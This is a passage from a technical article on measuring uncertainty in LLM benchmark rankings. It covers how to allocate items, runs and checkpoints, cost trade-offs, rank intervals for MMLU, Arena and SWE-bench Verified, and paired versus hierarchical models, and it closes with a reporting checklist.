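All four designs average over 5,000 answers, so they reduce rerun noise equally, but they differ in which other errors they average out. Ten runs on the same items leave the interaction and checkpoint errors unchanged, so ten times as many answers reduce the standard deviation only from 2.7 to 1.9 points. By the earlier criterion of 2.8 standard errors, the first design has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5.3 points, and the last design has the same chance of detecting a difference of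 3.3 points.

With one run per checkpoint, the best number of checkpoints is:

√(checkpoint variance × answers / interaction variance) = √(0.0001 × 5,000 / 0.03) ≈ 4

Four checkpoints with 1,250 items each would give almost the same precision as five with 1,000. The calculation assumes that the checkpoints are far enough apart in training to be independent, and treats the training seed as fixed.

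For two released models, the checkpoint variance is no longer error and other checkpoints are irrelevant. The same 5,000 answers then give:

| Design for one released checkpoint | Standard deviation of the difference |
|---|---|
| 500 items × 10 runs | 1.3 points |
| 1,000 items × 5 runs | 1.0 point |
| 2,500 items × 2 runs | 0.8 points |
| 5,000 items × 1 run | 0.7 points |

The best design therefore depends on the claim. The 5,000-item test is the best here, although it was among the less precise when checkpoints counted as error. If the claim covers only the items in the test, the interaction also drops out, and every design gives 0.6 points.

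These comparisons assume that a new item costs nothing. Suppose that writing and checking an item costs $20 and that each answer costs $0.50, so one more run of an item on both systems costs $1. Then 500 items with ten runs cost 500 × ($20 + $10) = $15,000, while 5,000 items with one run cost $105,000. For $15,000, the tester could also buy 714 items with one run, for a standard deviation of 1.9 points, or 300 items with 30 runs, for 1.5 points. Ten runs on 500 items, at 1.3 points, are better than either. The best number of runs is:

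√((rerun noise / interaction variance) × (cost of an item / cost of one more run on both systems))

With these figures it is √(3.33 × 20), or about eight. If answers cost ten times as much, it would be between two and three.

Hardy and colleagues report that running all the tests on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's nine benchmarks cost more than $47,000 in total. They project that a more even allocation would rank models about as reliably for $19,000. They estimate that 14 tasks per benchmark, costing $8,144, would be enough for a lower target, a generalisability coefficient of about 0.71. Adding tasks to a single benchmark would not have the same effect, because the choice of scaffold limits reliability.

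### Ranking intervals for MMLU

A tester can also choose what counts as error by changing the unit of a paired test, without fitting a hierarchical model. In the ICML workshop paper *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) ranked 15 models on MMLU in three ways, using 100 questions from each of the benchmark's 57 subjects and 100 wordings of the prompt.

For every pair of models, they tested whether the first was better and whether the second was better, with Holm's correction. They then counted the significant results. With 1 as the top rank, the interval for a model is:

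best possible rank = 1 + number of models that are significantly better

worst possible rank = number of models − number that are significantly worse

The average difference between two models is the same in all three analyses, but its standard error depends on the unit:

| Unit of the test | Units | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 570,000 | Each model has a single possible rank |
| One prompt wording, averaged over all questions | 100 | Nearly the same |
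| One subject, averaged over its questions and wordings | 57 | Intervals overlap, and three models could be fourth |

The first analysis treats 100 answers to the same question as independent, so it supports no claim beyond this set of questions and prompts. The second estimates how the ranking would change with new wordings, and the third how it would change with new subjects. Neuhof and Benjamini repeated the second analysis with only 57 wordings to check whether the third was less certain just because it had fewer units. The intervals hardly changed, so the models' relative performance does vary more between subjects than between prompts.

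Results for single subjects show the same variation. On clinical knowledge, the tests separated the models into several groups, but on virology they found almost no differences. In 27 of the 57 subjects, at least 14 of the 15 models could have been in the top three. The models may still differ by a few points in those subjects, because 100 questions are too few to detect a difference that small.

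The single ranks in the first analysis also depended on very small differences. When Neuhof and Benjamini counted only differences greater than two percentage points, the intervals overlapped in all three analyses.

Most of the rank intervals have marginal coverage, meaning each has a 95% chance of containing its model's true rank. That is enough for a reader interested in one model chosen in advance. A reader who picks the winner after looking at the table needs simultaneous coverage, a 95% chance that all the intervals contain their models' true ranks. Simultaneous intervals are wider because they correct for all pairs of models together.

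In *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) predict how a model will rank in a subject that the benchmark does not include. They compute a rank interval for each subject in the benchmark and combine these into a prediction interval. On MMLU, Llama-3-70B-Instruct stayed near the top across subjects, while other models moved up and down. Adding questions makes the average ranking more certain but doesn't remove these differences between subjects. A hospital choosing a model for one specialty should therefore look at the prediction interval as well as the average ranking.

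### Rank uncertainty on public leaderboards

Arena, a leaderboard on which people choose between two models' answers, already publishes a "rank spread" for each model. Neuhof and Benjamini used their own method to recompute it for 45 models from a public set of votes. About half of their intervals were identical to Arena's, and the rest were wider. OpenAI's o3, in second place, could have been anywhere from second to seventh under both methods.

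Xu and colleagues estimated rank probabilities for 173 systems on SWE-bench Verified by randomly resampling the benchmark's tasks 5,000 times and ranking the systems again each time. The two systems that tied for the lead, with scores of 79.2%, came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the resamples, and the third-place system came first in 26.4%. Thirteen systems were in the top tier.

These percentages probably exaggerate the uncertainty somewhat, because each resample has 268 tasks instead of 500, which makes its noise about 1.4 times as large. Xu and colleagues use small resamples because the ordinary bootstrap is unreliable when systems are tied. They prove that their method gives the right probabilities in very large samples if the systems in a tier are exactly equal. If real systems differ slightly, smaller resamples mix them up more often.

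The ordinary bootstrap, by contrast, gives rank intervals that are too narrow when systems are tied. In simulations by Neuhof and Benjamini, its intervals contained the true ranks 98% of the time without ties but only 66% of the time with them. If ten systems are equally good, any of ten ranks is correct for each, but the resamples still tend to put the systems that happened to score well near the top. Ranks from posterior draws can have the same problem, because systems almost never tie exactly within a draw.

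Choosing the highest of many noisy scores also tends to select a system that was lucky, an effect called the winner's curse. Xu and colleagues estimate that it inflated the leaders' scores by 0.9 points. In 2025 the top score on the benchmark rose 13 times, seven of them by less than 0.9 points. They tested their correction for this effect by using half of each benchmark's tasks to choose the leader and the other half to measure its accuracy. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction reduced the average error in the leader's score from 2.38 to 0.73 points. Shrinkage in a hierarchical model also lowers the highest scores.

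Other analyses of SWE-bench Verified agree that its leaders are hard to separate, but they group the systems differently. Dong et al. (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, put the top ten in one tier, although the ten split into two tiers in 59% of task resamples. The largest gap between neighbours is 1.4 points, while their test has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 6.3 points. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) divides 30 entries into groups of 19 and 11 with Holm's correction, but another of its rules gives three groups. The number of systems "tied for first" depends on the rule as well as the data, so a leaderboard that publishes tiers should state its rule.

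The best systems are often the hardest to separate, because estimates of ability become imprecise when a system solves nearly every item. As Stanford AIMS Lab points out, the order at the top can therefore be unreliable even when the overall coefficient is high.

Some testers keep adding runs until the leading system is clearly ahead. With ordinary intervals, this produces too many false winners, because each check of the results is another opportunity for a lead to appear by chance. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) gives rank intervals that keep their simultaneous coverage after every completed run. The guarantee applies to ranks on the benchmark's own items, so it does not account for uncertainty from the choice of items.

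### The full model or paired standard errors

When every system has answered the same items equally often, the hierarchical model and a simple comparison of scores usually give the same order. In a Rasch model, the system with more correct answers always has the higher estimated ability. A two-parameter model can give a different order because it puts more weight on items with high discrimination.

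The probabilities are also similar. Suppose one released system in the worked example leads another by 3 points after one run on 500 items. The paired standard error is 2.3 points, so under a flat prior the leader has a 91% probability of being better. If true abilities have a standard deviation of 3 points, partial pooling reduces the expected lead to 2.3 points and the probability to 88%, a difference that would change few decisions.

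The methods give different results when the claim includes variation that comparing items cannot measure. If the claim covers other checkpoints, the standard deviation in the example rises to 2.7 points, and the 91% falls to 87% even before shrinkage. But the full model can make this correction only if the tester has tested several checkpoints or has a prior from earlier training runs.

The two methods also handle missing data differently. A paired test can use only the items that both systems have answered, while a hierarchical model can link systems through other systems and items. This is the main argument for using the model on agent leaderboards, but it works only if there are enough links. Hardy and colleagues compared their estimated rankings with the order of the raw scores. The rank correlation ranged from 0.62 to 0.96 across benchmarks when they fitted all nine together, and from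 0.11 to 0.34 when they fitted each one alone.

They attribute the low values to strong shrinkage and to having too few results to separate model effects from scaffold effects easily. Raw scores are an imperfect standard because they include scaffold effects that the statistical model is supposed to remove. Even so, a tester whose fitted ranking barely resembles the raw scores should find out why before publishing it.

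The paired test works better than a hierarchical model for comparing closely related systems, because the hierarchical model treats all pairs as equally similar unless the tester knows the model families and includes them in it.

Models with these extra assumptions also take longer to fit. The joint model of Hardy and colleagues took about 5.5 hours to fit on a laptop processor, and their checks that left out one part of the data at a time took 57 hours. The tester has to choose priors and decide which effects are exchangeable. A spreadsheet can calculate a paired standard error, which assumes only that the items, or groups of items, are independent and numerous enough.

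A Bayesian method can also fail to separate the sources of variation. One of the ranking methods in *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) treats repeated answers to an item as separate items. With ten runs on 500 items, it would give the difference in the worked example a standard deviation of 1.0 point, instead of 1.3 for new items or 0.6 for the same 500 items.

The paired standard error is the better starting point for most comparisons of released models on shared items. The hierarchical model is worth the extra work for planning tests, combining incomplete data, and making claims about training recipes, prompts or scaffolds. If the two methods disagree about a pair of models with complete data, the most likely causes are the hierarchical model's prior and its assumption that all pairs are equally alike.

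### A reporting checklist

- State what the ranking compares (released models, complete agents or training recipes) and whether it should hold for new items, prompts, judges or scaffolds.
- Give the numbers of items, item sources, runs, checkpoints and training seeds for each system.
- Report each variance component with its interval and scale, and name the components that the design could not separate.
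- For systems close together in the ranking, give the difference, its paired standard error and the correlation between their results.
- Give the probability that one system beats the other, and a rank interval for each system. Say whether the intervals have marginal or simultaneous coverage.
- State the rule for forming groups, and call systems equivalent only if the data support a margin chosen in advance.
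- List the priors and show whether the order changes under other reasonable ones.
- Release the result of every answer, with labels for the item, its source, the run and the checkpoint.
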